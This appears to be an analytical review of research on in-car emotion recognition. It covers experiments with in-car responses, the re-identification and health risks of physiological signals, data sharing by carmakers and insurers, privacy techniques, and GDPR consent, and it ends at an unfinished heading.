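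Jonsson and colleagues conclude that a car must detect the driver's emotion and adapt its voice to it. But a wrong estimate would produce the mismatch between voice and emotion that went with more accidents in their own study. Suppose a mismatch doubles the accident rate and drivers are cheerful 90% of the time. A voice that is always energetic would be mismatched 10% of the time, giving 1.1 times as many accidents as perfect matching. A detector that is right 70% of the time would give 1.3 times as many, so in this case the car would do better to keep the energetic voice.

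They also warn that a voice that changed too quickly would be tiring and disturbing. In earlier work they cite, telling people about their bad driving helped only when the message blamed road conditions instead of the driver.

*EmpathicGPS* comes closer to a working system because the driver's measured arousal controlled the navigation voice. Eighteen people in a simulator followed directions from a voice that stayed neutral, mirrored their arousal or did the opposite. Adapting the voice significantly affected their self-ratings and some aspects of their driving, so its tone can matter even when the driver only has to follow directions.

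### Lights, faces and a sympathetic assistant

A larger experiment from BMW found no safety benefit. In *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019), 60 BMW employees wrote down a personal memory that made them angry or sad. They then drove five times in a simulator, retelling the memory aloud for the first five minutes of each drive. On one drive, the car did not respond. The other four each tested a different response: coloured light, an angry or sad face on the central screen, a voice assistant that offered to turn on the radio, and a more sympathetic assistant that said it sometimes felt the same way.

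None of the responses improved driving. The coloured light made it worse, with cars wandering significantly more within their lane than with no response. Among angry drivers, the standard deviation of lane position reached 0.23 metres with the light on, close to the researchers' threshold of 0.25 metres for unsafe driving.

The effects on mood were also small. Anger and sadness faded whatever the car did. They faded most with the sympathetic assistant, but the difference from no response was not statistically significant. Drivers did find the ride with this assistant more pleasant. Braun and colleagues call it the most effective of the four, which is a fair ranking but gives little indication of how much it helped.

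Drivers disliked some of the car's responses. Twenty-six people found the face on the screen disturbing or stressful, and a third found the light disturbing. Nine found the sympathetic assistant distracting. Several drivers complained of being patronised, even though the car was responding to an emotion that the researchers had induced. A car that told a calm driver they seemed angry would probably annoy them more.

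Hassib, Braun and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reached the opposite conclusion about light in *Detecting and Influencing Driver Emotions using Psycho-physiological Sensors and Ambient Light*. Twelve people watched sad music clips from DEAP, then drove in a simulator with annoying traffic. On two of the stressful rides, a blue or orange light came on for 30 seconds in every minute. While it was on, the standard deviation of lane position was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 metres for whole rides.

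That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a car's position usually varies less over 30 seconds than over six minutes. The researchers also report steadier driving when the light was on than when it was off during the same ride, but whole rides with the light were no steadier than the ride without it. Any improvement may therefore have disappeared when the light went off.

The light ran on a timer, yet several drivers believed it was reacting to their body signals or ratings. Some felt it was warning them or criticising their driving, and one felt watched. So people may change their behaviour because they think the car is judging them, whether or not its estimate is accurate.

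Music may be the more acceptable choice. In *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles* (Berens, Kitting and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tried five responses in a simulator while imagining they were sad, late or faced with an aggressive driver. A researcher triggered each response by hand. Participants rated music 1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2 for its power to influence their emotions, with lighting second and animated emojis last.

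These ratings measure what people imagined would work, since the researchers recorded no driving data. The responses also came in the same order every time. In interviews beforehand, five of the 23 participants said they must be able to switch such a system off completely, and four wanted a physical switch.

Some helpful responses may not need an emotion estimate. Hassib and colleagues describe work by Harris and Nass in which a voice reduced drivers' frustration by telling them that other people's annoying actions were unintentional. A car could play such a message when its cameras detect another vehicle cutting in, without measuring anything about the driver.

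### Breathing guides can slow breathing and cause crashes

Breathing is an attractive target because a sensor can measure it directly and a driver can control it, but the clearest evidence of harm comes from a breathing guide. In *Studying Personalized Just-in-time Auditory Breathing Guides and Potential Safety Implications*, Zepf, El Haouij and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 24 people driving through a simulated city while a chest sensor measured their breathing.

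Each person's target was usually 20% above their resting rate, so someone who took 12 breaths a minute at rest had a target of 14.4. Whenever breathing was faster than the target, the system played one of two guides. The obvious guide used one chord for breathing in and another for breathing out. The subtle one made background noise rise and fall so gently that most people didn't notice. Each person drove for five minutes with each guide and another five with steady noise.

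| | Steady noise | Subtle guide | Obvious guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with breathing at or below the target | 15% | 12% | 63% |
| Crashes compared with steady noise | – | No clear change | Significantly more |
| Speeding compared with steady noise | – | No clear change | Significantly more |

The guide that worked was the one that made driving more dangerous. It also did not measurably calm drivers, since neither skin conductance nor self-rated stress differed significantly between the drives. Less experienced drivers rated the obvious guide as more stressful than the subtle one. One participant compared it to a phone call, and another said it added stress during and after crashes.

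Part of the problem was that the trigger used a resting baseline, which is a poor guide to normal breathing while driving. With steady noise, people breathed faster than their target 85% of the time, so the system would have intervened during most ordinary driving.

Vibration may distract drivers less than sound. *Just Breathe* (Paredes, Zhou and colleagues) compared seat vibration with spoken instructions, with 24 people in a simulator. *AmbientBreath* (Lee, Elhaouij and Picard, 2021) reports that drivers slowed their breathing while continuing to drive safely.

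*Calm Commute* (Balters, Mauriello and colleagues, 2020) then tested the vibrating seat in a real car, with 24 commuters driving around an empty underground garage. Half received three minutes of vibration during each of two drives, one of which followed a stressful arithmetic task and heavy metal music. On that drive, their breathing slowed from 16.5 to 12.3 breaths a minute. On the calmer drive, it slowed from 14.2 to 12.1, a change that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

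Nobody braked hard or drifted severely out of the lane. Minor lane departures rose slightly but not significantly during the vibration, and camera faults left lane measurements for only 16 sessions. Heart rate variability rose in the stressed drivers, but slow breathing can raise it without any change in mood. Some feedback raised the concern that the exercise might be unsafe for someone already tired. The garage had no traffic or pedestrians, so the test provides little evidence about driving on a busy street.

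Lee and colleagues, from MIT and Hyundai, tried to make breathing guides less demanding by using gentle changes in sound, sometimes combined with light or air from the dashboard. In two simulator experiments with 23 and 31 people, the guides slowed breathing only after a short training session, and they did not change how focused or mentally loaded drivers felt. People followed the guides more readily when the simulated car drove itself, which may be the safest time to offer them.

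### What cars use in 2026

The systems in these experiments were research prototypes, although staff from BMW, Toyota and Hyundai worked on several of them. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* describes real-road tests of a Toyota Prius running OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that controls steering, acceleration and braking while the driver supervises. The researchers added the wristband used in those tests. OpenPilot itself monitors drivers only with a camera that checks whether they are looking at the road.

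*Does Your Car Know If You're An Aggressive Driver?* (Mihalascu, October 2026) reports that most cars have no dedicated feature that labels their owners as aggressive. Many could support one because they already measure acceleration, braking and cornering. But a sudden stop may be reckless or may avoid a collision, and sensor data alone cannot reliably distinguish the two.

A smartwatch connection or a sensor in a seat or steering wheel does not show that a car can recognise mood. Carmakers may be able to sell heart monitors and fatigue warnings that use the same sensors long before mood recognition works, because it is much harder to verify how a driver feels than to check a pulse reading or whether the driver is becoming too tired to drive. Patents and concept cars are even weaker evidence, since a company can describe a mood-sensing car without testing it on any drivers.

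## What the recordings reveal besides emotion and who can obtain them

A heart monitor or skin sensor collects the same signals whether or not the car can estimate the driver's mood from them. Several papers on emotion recognition nevertheless recommend such sensors as more private than cameras. Liu, Gedeon and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Recognition Through Observer's Physiological Signals*, argue that physiological signals protect people better because faces, voices and gestures almost always reveal identity, appearance and behaviour. Can, Mahesh and André (2023), in *Approaches, applications, and challenges in physiological emotion recognition*, give "relatively fewer privacy issues" as one reason researchers adopted physiological signals. *Emotion Detection in Older Adults Using Physiological Signals from Wearable Sensors* (2025) makes a similar case for using wearables in hospitals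 and assisted living, where they would remove the need for facial recognition.

The argument that physiological sensors are more private than cameras has some force, because someone looking at a plot of a driver's skin conductance cannot see the driver's face or passengers, or hear their conversation. But software can find things in the signals that a person cannot. The sensors also don't always replace the camera. The system in *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (2026) uses infrared video of the driver's face together with heart rate, breathing rate and sweating around the nose.

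Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing*, also call body signals "relatively privacy-preserving", but their results cast some doubt on this. Their model, which used ten seconds of ECG to distinguish positive from negative emotions, was right 95.6% of the time for people in its training data and 69.9% for others. The test that gave the higher figure used pieces of the same recordings for training and testing, so part of the 26-point gap may come from how recognisable each person's ECG is.

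### Recognising someone from a heartbeat

The shape of an ECG depends on the anatomy of the heart and the route that electrical impulses take through it. The shape of a pulse wave also depends on the arteries. Because these features differ between people, software can use the recordings for verification (deciding whether two recordings come from the same person) or identification (searching stored recordings for a match).

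The usual measure for verification is the equal error rate. A system accepts two recordings as being from the same person if they are similar enough. A stricter cut-off rejects more strangers but also more genuine matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. It is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for guessing.

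Recordings from a single session share electrode positions, posture and skin condition, so software may recognise the session instead of the person. Three recent studies show how much this matters. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on ECGs from exercise tests at a Marseille hospital and also tested it on public recordings made at the fingers. *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used optical pulse sensors on the wrist. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) used EEG from 345 people who averaged 17 sessions each.

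| Signal | Study | People | Time between recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, eight leads | Thiebaud and colleagues | 262 | Same session | 1.0% |
| ECG, eight leads | Thiebaud and colleagues | 64 | Typically about a year | 5.6% |
| ECG, fingers | Thiebaud and colleagues | 63 | About 3 months | 3.9% |
| ECG, fingers | Thiebaud and colleagues | 78 | About 4 years | 10.0% |
| Pulse, wrist | Tang and colleagues | 28 | Same day | 3.5% |
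| Pulse, wrist | Tang and colleagues | 32 | 1 day | 26.1% |
| Pulse, wrist | Tang and colleagues | 32 | 3 days | 33.2% |
| EEG | Fallahi and colleagues | 345 in the dataset | 1 day | 6.7% |
| EEG | Fallahi and colleagues | 345 in the dataset | 1 year | 14.3% |

The ECG is the most lasting of these signatures, but its error rate depends on the model. Each ECG lead shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. When Thiebaud and colleagues fed all eight leads into one network, the error rose from 1.7% within a session to 16.4% across sessions. They suspect that such a network learns where the electrodes were placed. Training a separate network for each lead and averaging the scores gave the much better rates in the table.

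An agitated driver could still be identified from their heartbeat. Comparing heartbeats at rest with heartbeats at peak exercise gave an error rate of 1.7% within a session and 7.8% across sessions. The finger recordings are the closest to what electrodes in a steering wheel would record, but they came from volunteers at rest, without road vibration or a loosening grip.

The pulse at the wrist is much less reliable from one day to the next. Even the same-day error rate of 3.5% applies only after software discarded about three-quarters of the comparisons because of poor signal quality. The best error rate on recordings from 15 people wearing the Empatica E4 was 17.4%. Tang and colleagues also report 5.3% after two days, but that is probably a misprint, since the AUROC was slightly lower than after one day. *Seeing Red* (2020), which measured the pulse with phone cameras, found average error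 rates mostly above 20% when the recordings came from different sessions.

Other pulse studies are less reassuring about anonymity. Yadav, Abbas and Hatzinakos (2017), in *Evaluation of PPG Biometrics for Authentication in different states*, report error rates of 0.5% to 6% across different emotions, exercise and gaps in time. Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me by My Pulse*, cite an experiment in which identification was 98% accurate within one session and 87.1% across two. Their own system used four seconds of pulse data from a wristband to identify which of 26 people was wearing it, and was right 88% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. Successive windows of data overlapped by half, which would inflate the accuracy if overlapping windows were divided between the training and test sets.

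### Identifying the people in DEAP

DEAP's participants are also easy to identify from their recordings. In *Affective EEG-Based Person Identification Using the Deep Learning Approach* (Wilaiprasitporn, Ditthapron and colleagues, 2018), a deep network identified which of the 32 people had produced a ten-second piece of EEG. It was right 99.9% to 100% of the time, whatever the person's valence and arousal ratings. Five electrodes at the front of the head were enough for 99% accuracy. Shao and colleagues cite a study that used DEAP's pulse signal instead and reached 90% accuracy from two seconds of data and 95% from eight.

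The EEG result is hard to interpret. Wilaiprasitporn and colleagues say they kept all the pieces of a clip in the same set, but also that the test set held 10% of the pieces, divided evenly among the participants. Each person had 30 pieces, six from each of five clips, so 10% would be three pieces, or only half a clip.

DEAP has one session per person, so even a perfect split could not show whether the signature lasts. *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication* (2017) calls training and testing on recordings from the same day a "biased" set-up. An EEG recorded from a former DEAP participant today would be more than a decade newer than the original, and Fallahi and colleagues found that the error rate doubled in one year. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) reasonably concludes that EEG carries a real risk of re-identification,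 but that identifying people reliably over long periods is still difficult.

### Finding one record among thousands

A low error rate can still produce many wrong matches. Suppose someone compares a driver's ECG with 1,000 stored ECGs, one of which is the driver's. At an equal error rate of 5.6%, the system would accept the right record 94.4% of the time, but it would also accept about 56 of other people's records. At 26.1%, the rate for a wrist pulse one day later, it would accept about 261 of them.

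Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025) tested such a search in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*. They used ECGs from 72,455 hospital patients and held back some of the patients for testing. Given one ECG from a known patient, their program had to find the same person's other ECG in an anonymous collection by choosing the most similar record.

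| ECGs in the collection | Correct first choice | Correct if sex and age decade are also known | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% | 0.01% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% | 0.005% |

The program could also flag when its first choice was probably right, by checking how much closer that match was than the second. In searches among 1,000 records, it flagged 29% of its first choices, and almost all of those were right. An intruder could therefore ignore the doubtful matches and still identify many people. However, these were full hospital ECGs, and a watch or steering wheel records less detail.

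*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy in re-identifying people across five public datasets, but this is weaker evidence of a practical threat. The hypothetical attacker had training data from the same public datasets as the recordings to be identified, so success did not depend on a person's ECG staying recognisable for months. The datasets also came from different equipment and mostly from patients with different heart problems, which makes the people in them easier to tell apart.

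A wearable company usually knows its customers' names already, so the risk of someone being identified from their heartbeat arises when the company shares recordings with the names removed. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) matches the pulse from a wearable with a pulse measured at the same moment by another device, including a camera. With 33 people, its balanced accuracy was 95.5% without any earlier recording of the wearer. A driver-facing camera could, in principle, link an unnamed wristband recording to a face in the same way. But the participants were sitting or standing, and the in-car tests in *PhysDrive* show that cameras can be poor at measuring the pulse on the road.

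### Age, habits and health

*WavesFM* (2026) tests what a model can infer from long-term wearable recordings. Its results range from almost certain to little better than guessing.

| Trait | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Male sex | 0.992 |
| Aged 50 or over | 0.951 |
| Obesity | 0.913 |
| Frequent alcohol use | 0.781 |
| Current smoking | 0.765 |
| Frequent sugar consumption | 0.617 |

Sex and age are not very sensitive in themselves, but knowing them made Macierzanka and colleagues' search much more successful, and here they can be inferred from the signals themselves. Exact age is harder to infer. In *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026), a model that used only the pulse of surgical patients was wrong by an average of 9.3 years, compared with 11.9 for the baseline. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026), which uses both pulse and ECG, reports an R² of 0.61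 for age.

The alcohol result concerns drinking habits rather than drunkenness. A model that recognises frequent drinkers from their resting pulse, for example, might give the same answer when they are sober. The result is therefore good evidence that an insurer might learn something about a customer's drinking from wristband data, though it does little to show that a car could use such data to detect a drunk driver.

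An ECG can reveal heart rhythm disorders more directly, since doctors use it to diagnose them. Macierzanka and colleagues used an existing program to find atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, in ten-second hospital ECGs. They cite evidence that the program outperforms medical professionals. They also found that patients whose ECGs differed more from one another had a higher risk of death. A steering wheel that records an ECG to estimate stress could therefore collect signs of a disease the driver does not know about, though its single lead would show less than a hospital machine.

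For *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Apple and the University of Southern California trained a model on watch and phone data from about 162,000 people and tested it on 57 health-related tasks. Their examples of what such data might also reveal include current pregnancy, sleep quality, past smoking, high blood pressure and beta blocker use. They report that the model did especially well on sleep. They expected changes in walking and activity to help detect pregnancy, so a sensor worn only while driving would miss much of the evidence.

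That model used 27 everyday measures, such as resting heart rate, step count and walking speed, rather than raw heartbeats. The researchers reduced these measures to hourly values over a week. Summarising a detailed signal can remove the shape of a heartbeat but still reveal information about the wearer's health.

### What a car adds

A wristband can show that a driver's heart rate rose at 14:10, and the car's location data can show that they had just parked outside a clinic, a courthouse or a former partner's home. The American privacy group EPIC reports in *On the Road to Risk* (October 2026) that vehicles now routinely collect and transmit data on driving behaviour, location and the use of in-car functions. Seat sensors and paired phones may also show that the driver had a passenger.

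Removing the driver's name does little to protect these data. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a map of one researcher's movements over a week that revealed where the researcher lived and worked. It also cites an argument that location and activity data from sensors can't be fully anonymised. A stress record that includes location is therefore easy to trace to a person, even if the pulse data alone would not identify them.

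Location also makes a weak emotion detector more informative, because estimates from repeated visits to the same place can be combined. Avramidis and colleagues' best result for reactions to events corresponds to a detector that is correct about 62% of the time. Suppose a driver visits one address 21 times and is tense every time, and the car makes one independent estimate per visit. There is about an 87% chance that most of the estimates will indicate tension. So a detector too inaccurate to choose a song could still show fairly reliably where a driver tends to be tense.

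The record would not show why a driver's heart rate rose at a particular address. A difficult parking space or a steep flight of steps could raise it on every visit, and the repetition would make it more convincing to mistake the rise for emotion. A person reading the record would see the same address and the same peak each week, and might attribute the peak to whoever lives there.

### From the wrist to an insurer

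A wristband usually sends its readings to a phone app, which may pass them to the wearable company's servers. If the driver connects the app to the car, the car can also receive the readings and send them to the carmaker over its own mobile connection. Each company may then hold a copy, and deleting one does not delete the others.

*What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 106 people who used a health or fitness app or watch, in which 53% did not know how their device transmitted, stored or handled their information. The respondents were a convenience sample, so the share may differ among wearable users in general. The review also warns that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell data, and that removing names may give a false sense of security.

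Carmakers have already shared driving data in ways that surprised their customers. In the best-known case, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors in January 2025 of selling drivers' location and driving data without adequate consent. According to the Mozilla Foundation, two US senators reported that Honda also passed on the data of drivers who had joined a feedback programme in its app, and that the mention of a data broker was buried in the small print. The programme appeared to offer savings, but insurers have used driving data to raise premiums as well as to lower them.

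The practice goes beyond two companies. An investigation by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports found that driving data often reach insurers and lenders (reported in ClickOnDetroit, 2025, *Consumer Reports: Is your car spying on you?*). Nearly all the carmakers it asked refused to name the companies that receive their data. Drivers can often ask a carmaker to stop sharing, but they may lose useful features. Fortune (2023) quotes a Tesla privacy notice warning that opting out of data collection could lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability" if the company cannot alert the driver to a fault.

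None of these reports covers heartbeats, skin conductance or mood estimates. The table separates what they describe from what might happen if cars collected such data.

| Recipient | Reported for car data | Feared for emotion data |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Use driving data to set premiums | Charge more to drivers who seem angry or unwell |
| Lenders | Use driving data to set loan terms | Treat lasting stress as a sign of money trouble |
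| Data brokers | Received data from Honda drivers | Combine moods with purchases and addresses, then resell them |
| Police | Half of major brands said they would share data without a court order | Treat a peak in stress as a sign of guilt |
| Employers | Proposals for alerts to fleet managers | Discipline or dismiss a driver over an estimate |
| A partner | Greater risks for targets of domestic violence | Learn which visits make the driver anxious or happy |

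Michigan Public's *Carmakers are failing the privacy test* (2023) reported the figure for police from a study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The figure describes what carmakers said they would do, not how often police have obtained data.

A partner may be the hardest recipient to guard against, because they can get the data without a deal with the carmaker. If two people share a car and one controls the account, that person may be able to see the other's journeys in the app. Encryption and rules against selling data don't stop someone who has the password. If the app also showed a stress record, an abusive partner could learn where someone went and perhaps how they felt when they arrived.

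### When others treat an estimate as a fact

A wrong estimate may do more harm than an accurate one, since the driver has done nothing to deserve the consequences. Suppose an insurer looks for frequent drinkers using a model with an AUROC of 0.781, as in WavesFM. If the scores of frequent drinkers and other people follow bell curves of equal width, the model can classify about 71% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 customers of whom 150 drink frequently, it would correctly flag about 107 drinkers and wrongly flag about 247 other people. If the insurer charged everyone flagged a higher premium, about seven in ten of those paying more would not be frequent drinkers.

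Anger scores could be even less fair. In an hour of driving, the 70% detector from the earlier alarm example would label about 18 minutes as angry for a driver who is never angry, and about 19 for one who is angry for three minutes. Nearly all of each score would be errors, so more driving would not make the comparison fair.

Small differences between people could then reverse the ranking. If heat, a medicine or a poorly fitting wristband raised the calm driver's false alarm rate from 30% to 35%, that driver would be recorded as angry for 21 minutes in an hour and look worse than the angrier one. Collecting data for a year would make this result more consistent but no more accurate.

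Misidentifying people creates another kind of false record. In Wang and colleagues' test, the system wrongly matched 15.6% of people who were not enrolled to someone who was. In the hospital search among 20,000 ECGs, the top match was wrong 60% of the time. A broker who accepted every match would record many people's heart conditions under the wrong names.

Drivers would find such errors hard to dispute because nobody has an independent record of how they felt, whereas a speeding record can be challenged with a receipt or another camera. The driver's own word may count for little. When a WESAD participant reported feeling cheerful after the stress test, Siirtola and colleagues trusted their models over the participant's rating. That did no harm in a laboratory, but an employer who reasoned the same way could dismiss a driver's denial as further evidence of a bad temper.

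### Processing the signals in the car

The simplest protection is to keep the recordings in the car or the wearable device. The device holds perhaps a minute of signals in memory, estimates the driver's emotion, acts on the estimate and overwrites the signals. Because the recordings never reach the carmaker's servers, hackers could not steal them from there, and the company could not sell them or give them to police.

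Running the model on the device need not reduce accuracy, because a model gives the same output wherever it runs. Accuracy falls only if the device isn't powerful enough to run the best model. Tang and colleagues compared their 39,000-parameter network with one about 12 times as large. Both were identifying people from their pulse while they kept still, so the results are only a rough guide for emotion. The small network had an error rate of 6% on one wristband, against 9% for the large one, but did slightly worse on E4 recordings, at 23% against 20%. Shao and colleagues ran a complete recognition system on a smartwatch, so a car should have ample computing power.

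Deleting the recordings immediately also leaves the carmaker with none for retraining the model, which may be necessary because Sakimura and colleagues found that the link between signals and arousal can change within months. A driver might also need the deleted recordings to prove an estimate wrong. Deletion does not protect the driver's privacy if the car keeps a log of the estimates, or if a later software update makes the car start sending the signals.

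### Sending only the estimate

When information has to leave the car, as with a proposed alert to a fleet manager, the car can send "high stress" or "low stress" instead of the underlying signals. An EmbracePlus takes 3,840 pulse readings a minute, and replacing them with one label removes the shape of the heartbeat and most clues to a rhythm disorder. The response inside the car stays just as accurate, but the company can't run an improved model on data from old journeys.

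The estimate is still personal, and it may be what the driver wanted to hide. With a time and place attached, it would also allow the kind of inference about an address described above. Erturk and colleagues' work with hourly summaries also suggests that simple measures can reveal a lot when a company keeps enough of them.

A stricter version sends data only when the device detects an important event. The paper on the ethics of detecting cardiac arrest considers sending a wearer's location only if the algorithm detects an arrest, instead of tracking them continuously. This suits a rare emergency that can be detected reliably, but it works badly for anger, because most of the 70% detector's alerts would be false.

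### Learning from many drivers without collecting their recordings

Federated learning lets a company improve a model without gathering everyone's recordings in one place. The company sends the current model to each car, which adjusts the model's weights using its own driver's data. The car returns only the adjusted weights, and the company combines them, giving more influence to cars with more data:

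new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w is the value of a weight from one car and n is the number of windows used to train it. If one car returns 0.6 after training on 100 windows and another returns 0.8 after training on 300, the new weight is 0.75.

The weights can still leak information. In this example, the owner of the first car could work out the second car's value from the average and the window counts. With thousands of cars, an outsider can no longer do this calculation, but the company receives each car's weights unless it adds encryption that reveals only their sum. Changes in the weights may show how unusual a driver's body is. Federated learning also protects only the training stage, so a participating car could still send every mood estimate to an insurer.

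Its effect on accuracy depends on how much drivers differ. If skin conductance rises strongly with stress in one driver and hardly at all in another, an average model may suit neither. The driving results described earlier came from recordings researchers gathered in one place, so they do not measure this loss of accuracy. Each car would also need ratings from its driver.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. A program adds random noise so that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

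Adding noise to protect privacy makes averages over many people only slightly less accurate. Suppose a carmaker wants to know the average share of driving time that 1,000 drivers spend under high stress, as estimated by their cars' sensors. One driver's data can change that average by at most 0.1 percentage points. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.1 points.

Protecting a single driver's estimate reduces accuracy far more. The car could use randomised response, sending the detector's estimate with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite one otherwise. The table shows the calculated effect on a detector that is right 70% of the time.

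| ε for each estimate | Chance that the car sends its true estimate | Accuracy of what it sends |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% |

At ε = 3, the message is almost as useful as before, but it reveals the car's estimate 95% of the time. Each additional message weakens the protection further, because the values of ε add up. Sixty estimates at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 60, which guarantees almost no privacy. Someone who received all 60 could average out much of the noise and learn whether the driver had been stressed for most of the hour.

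Wang and colleagues recommend differential privacy and federated learning for sharing ECGs, but note that simply adding noise to an ECG often makes it less useful for diagnosis. For drivers, differential privacy suits statistics about a fleet much better than a report on one person.

### Taking identity out of the signal

A more ambitious approach tries to remove the features that identify a person while keeping those that relate to emotion. Engineers can train one network to transform the signal, a second to estimate emotion from the result and a third to identify the person. They adjust the first network to minimise

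emotion error − λ × identification error

The minus sign rewards the network for making the person harder to identify, and the number λ (lambda) sets how much weight this gets relative to estimating emotion.

Wilaiprasitporn and colleagues' results suggest that hiding identity in these signals might be difficult, because people in DEAP were equally recognisable in every emotional state. A transformation that defeats one identification network may also fail against another. An attacker could collect transformed signals from known people and train a new network to detect any remaining traces of identity.

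A simpler option is to take fewer readings a second. Shao and colleagues found that their system identified people about as well from 25 pulse readings a second as from higher rates, but much less well from 20. Hagos and colleagues' stress model reached its suspiciously high 99% on WESAD with only four readings a second. A low rate might therefore remove much of what identifies a person while keeping slow changes in arousal, although it would also lose heart rate variability. The two results come from different people and tasks, so they don't show how much accuracy in recognising emotion would be lost for a given gain in privacy.

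Removing identity may also remove the benefit of a personal model, which raised balanced accuracy for valence by about ten points in Alchieri and colleagues' tests. A car could avoid that loss by running the personal model on the original signal and removing identity only from the copy it sends. But if the copy preserved the timing of each heartbeat, someone with a video of the driver recorded at the same time might still match it to the copy, as *PPG as a Bridge* did with other devices.

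## Consent and the law

A carmaker can keep drivers' signals inside the car, but it might not do so unless the law requires it or customers demand it. The most important laws in the European Union are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR governs when a company may use personal data, which often depends on consent. The AI Act governs the system that estimates the driver's emotions, and it bans some uses even when the driver agrees. The United States has no general equivalent of either law and relies on state statutes and cases against individual companies.

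### What consent requires under the GDPR

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of six, and usually the most realistic for an optional feature such as mood sensing. Under Article 4, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Drivers have a free choice if they can refuse mood sensing and still use everything in the car that works without it. Specific consent covers a stated purpose, so a driver who lets the car choose music has not agreed that the carmaker may sell the data. An informed driver knows which company collects what data, and why. The driver must also actively agree, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count.

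Drivers can withdraw their consent at any time, and Article 7 requires this to be as easy as giving it. If drivers can turn the feature on with one tap, the carmaker cannot require a letter to turn it off.

The rules are stricter for health data. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception here is explicit consent. A driver could give this consent by confirming a sentence such as "I agree that the car may record my heartbeat to estimate stress".

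An ECG is almost certainly health data, because it can reveal heart disease. Months of heart rate or skin conductance readings probably are too, since the Court of Justice has interpreted the protected categories to include data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. Emotion is not a protected category, so the label "angry" may have weaker protection than the heart data used to infer it, although a record of lasting stress comes close to describing mental health.

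Under the GDPR, biometric data need special protection only when a company uses them to identify someone. A carmaker could avoid that rule by never using heartbeats to identify drivers, but it would still have to deal with the rule on health data.

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company reads information stored on a person's connected device, unless it needs the information for a service the person has asked for. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this rule to cars in its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles. It also recommended processing data inside the car where possible. If the carmaker cannot access the signals, an owner who uses the feature only for private purposes may fall under the GDPR's exemption for household activities.

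### An owner, a borrower, a passenger and an employee

Consent is easiest to get from a car's owner, but the usual method probably wouldn't make it valid. Buyers accept long terms covering the warranty, the app and the connected services, often on the day they collect the car. The GDPR requires a request for consent to be distinct from other matters, so the carmaker would have to ask separately about heart and skin data and give buyers a real option to refuse. A general warning that opting out may reduce functionality, like the one in Tesla's privacy notice, would make the choice less free if the lost functions didn't need those data. The carmaker would also have to ask again if a later software update used the signals for a new purpose.

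Someone who borrows or rents a car has not seen the terms the owner accepted, and the owner can't agree on their behalf. The European Data Protection Board acknowledged in its 2021 guidelines that consent may be difficult to obtain from people who drive borrowed, rented or second-hand cars. The car could ask each new driver for consent and leave the sensors off until it gets an answer, but it would first have to detect that the driver had changed. Recognising the driver's face or heartbeat would make that possible, but it would create another problem because the car would be using biometric data to identify people. It would be simpler to link emotion recognition to the driver's own phone and keep it off when that phone is absent.

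Consent is even harder to obtain from passengers. A cabin camera, microphone or seat sensor may measure them directly. The driver's wristband doesn't, but its data can still reveal something about a passenger if the driver's stress rises whenever that person gets in. Asking everyone who accepts a lift to sign a consent form would be impractical, and young children cannot give valid consent themselves. It is better to design the sensors so that they don't collect data about passengers.

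The main obstacle to valid consent from an employed driver is the employer's power over them. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, warn against relying on consent when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. A courier who is told that a stress-sensing wristband is voluntary may still fear losing shifts for refusing it. An employer would therefore usually need a different legal basis and, for health data, also a specific exception, such as a duty under employment law.

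| Person | Main problem with consent | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The request is buried in the terms of sale | A separate question, with the feature off by default |
| Borrower or renter | Someone else accepted the terms | Linking the feature to the driver's own phone |
| Passenger | Nobody asks, and there is no practical way to do so | Sensors that measure only the driver |
| Employed driver | Refusing may cost work | Not relying on consent |

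### What a driver can be told about an unreliable estimate

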